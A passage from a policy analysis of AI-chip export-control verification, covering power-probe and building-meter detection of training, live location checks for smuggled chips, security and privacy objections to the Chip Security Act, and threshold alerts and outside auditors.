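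The method also assumes that nobody has falsified the readings. A cloud customer usually cannot alter them, so a provider could use the classifier on its own customers. But an operator controls the software that reports the readings, so it could deceive a regulator by replaying readings recorded during harmless work.

#### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by measuring the current from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and unrelated computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

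They added 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. After they trained the classifier on other disguises, it caught at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four types. The hardest type to detect was fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model, mixed with ordinary inference. The classifier caught between 48 and 88 percent of this, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule based on the brief dip in power when the optimizer runs.

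The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so in the worst case a developer would need more than three times as many chips to finish on time. But the test favored the detector in one respect, because Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained a complete optimizer update. If updates were less frequent, a five-second recording might miss the most revealing moment. A regulator could record for longer, but it would also need access to the building and a way to stop the operator from tampering with the probe. The results also come from only one chip.

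#### A meter for the whole building

A meter on a data center's power supply would be easier to install than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a way to detect training from the building's power use. Training repeats the same steps at a fairly regular pace, so power use rises and falls in rhythm. The detector tracks that rhythm as it drifts, while smaller jobs run in the background. The paper uses only simulated data, so the method still needs a test in a real building, where cooling equipment and other machines also switch on and off.

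#### What a regulator could do with the answer

US export law does not prohibit training itself. The November 2026 rule depends on who the customer is and how many chips it can use, and a power reading cannot establish either. A classifier comes closest to being useful for the exception for recommender systems, but a retailer has to train its recommender too, so detecting training would not show whether the exception applied.

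Comparing power readings with a specific declaration may be more useful. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings in which an operator declares that an H200 is serving a finished model but hides short periods of training in between. If a license allowed a customer to run models but not train them, this kind of check could provide evidence of a breach where an allocation log could not.

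### The dispute over live monitoring

The main advantage of live checks is speed. In the Super Micro case, charges came about ten months after the largest alleged shipments. If the servers had been required to reply to a landmark server every day, the real ones would have stopped replying or replied too slowly within days of leaving for China. Dummy servers could not have replied in their place, because a server without a real chip has no key to sign a reply. This assumes that someone had enrolled the servers first and was following up when replies stopped.

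That follow-up takes staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that location checks would help BIS because it has too few people to trace smuggled chips through many companies and countries. A list of missing chips would tell an officer where to go first, but it could also overwhelm the agency. If operators have 500,000 enrolled chips abroad and 0.5 percent are off for repair or in storage on any day, BIS would have 2,500 chips to account for. It would do better to ignore most cases of a single missing chip and look for patterns, such as 240 chips from one hall disappearing on the same night.

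Live checks may also deter smugglers. A buyer in Shenzhen could keep stolen chips offline to avoid detection, but the chips would then miss their checks, and the last registered owner would have to explain the loss while the evidence was fresh. The owner could not rely on an unverified paper inventory.

#### Security

Opponents worry that a compulsory mechanism would give attackers a new way into the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the mechanism to the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in the 1990s that gave officials a way to read messages. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994, and companies never widely adopted it.

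The comparison is only partly fair, because Clipper was designed to give officials access to people's communications, while a timed reply reveals a chip's identity and approximate distance. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that software experts told Reuters location checks are possible without weakening a chip's security. Even so, code that every exported chip must run is an attractive target for attackers, and a flaw in it would affect data centers around the world.

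The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. This overstates the June text, which says only that nothing in the section may be read as directing the department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or anything that meaningfully undermines security. The text does not prohibit companies from adding such features or limit the department's other powers.

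#### Trade secrets and privacy

A live record of chip use could reveal when a company starts training a new model and how large the effort is. Competitors and foreign governments would pay for that information, and a government database could leak. Location data are less sensitive, though a complete map of a company's chip locations would still show where it is expanding.

The detailed power measurements that a regulator collects to detect training might also let someone steal the model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover an AI model's design and even its parameters. The regulator could reduce this risk by taking fewer measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with one sample in every 256, or about 39,000 a second instead of ten million. They did not test whether this lower rate would protect the model.

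Personal privacy is a smaller problem, since readings from a chip seldom identify anyone. The June text still directs the department to work out how its rules would apply in countries with privacy laws or laws that require companies to keep data in the country.

#### Trust among foreign buyers

Buyers abroad may not want chips that report to an American server. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing also condemned the plan to add the chip measures to the defense bill. China's objections matter little for chips it is not supposed to have, but there is a greater commercial risk that lawful buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf will share its suspicions and turn to other suppliers.

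In return, the June text would require the department to consider recommending looser export rules for countries that receive chips with these mechanisms. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, the department could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and foreign chips had become a large enough problem. Data centers might well accept a daily location check if it meant getting their next shipment in weeks instead of months.

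### Threshold alerts and outside auditors

Regulators could get much of the benefit of live oversight without receiving a live feed. One option is for the operator's software to watch the figures and report only when they cross a limit. The Malaysian operator in the earlier example can supply 757 H100 modules to Chinese customers before it reaches the US limit, if the limit applies to all of them combined. Its system could handle each request like this:

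| Chips available to restricted customers | Total TPP | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 699 | Up to 11,066,568 | Record the allocation as usual |
| 700 to 757 | 11,082,400 to 11,984,824 | Warn the compliance team and recheck who owns each customer |
| 758 or more | 12,000,656 or more | Refuse unless the system holds a valid license |

The operator would notify BIS only if someone overrode a refusal. The system would prevent many accidental violations because it acts before the customer gets access to the chips, and it needs no information about what customers are computing. But it depends on the ownership file, so a Chinese company that rents through an undetected front company would never trigger an alert.

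An outside auditor could handle location checks in a similar way. The auditor would run the landmark servers, compare the replies with a register of chips and ask the operator about any chip that had not replied for, say, a week. It would pass a case to BIS only if the operator had no good explanation or a reply came from an impossible place. The auditor would need serial numbers and sites but not customer names. Operators would have less reason to fear that their business plans would reach a government, and BIS would receive a short list of cases instead of millions of replies.

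If the operator chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has an incentive to accept weak excuses. A government could reduce that incentive by assigning auditors at random and rechecking some of their work. The auditor's register would also be valuable to thieves because it would list the locations of many of the world's most expensive chips. Splitting the register among several auditors would limit the damage from a break-in, but it would also make it harder to notice when a chip disappears from one auditor's region and reappears in another's.

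Power measurements could serve as a reason to inspect rather than as proof of a violation. An auditor might measure a random sample of chips at sites where a license limits what customers may do, then ask for the allocation log and job records if the readings did not match the declared work. Tests so far have produced false alarms, so cutting off a customer because of a single reading would be unwise.
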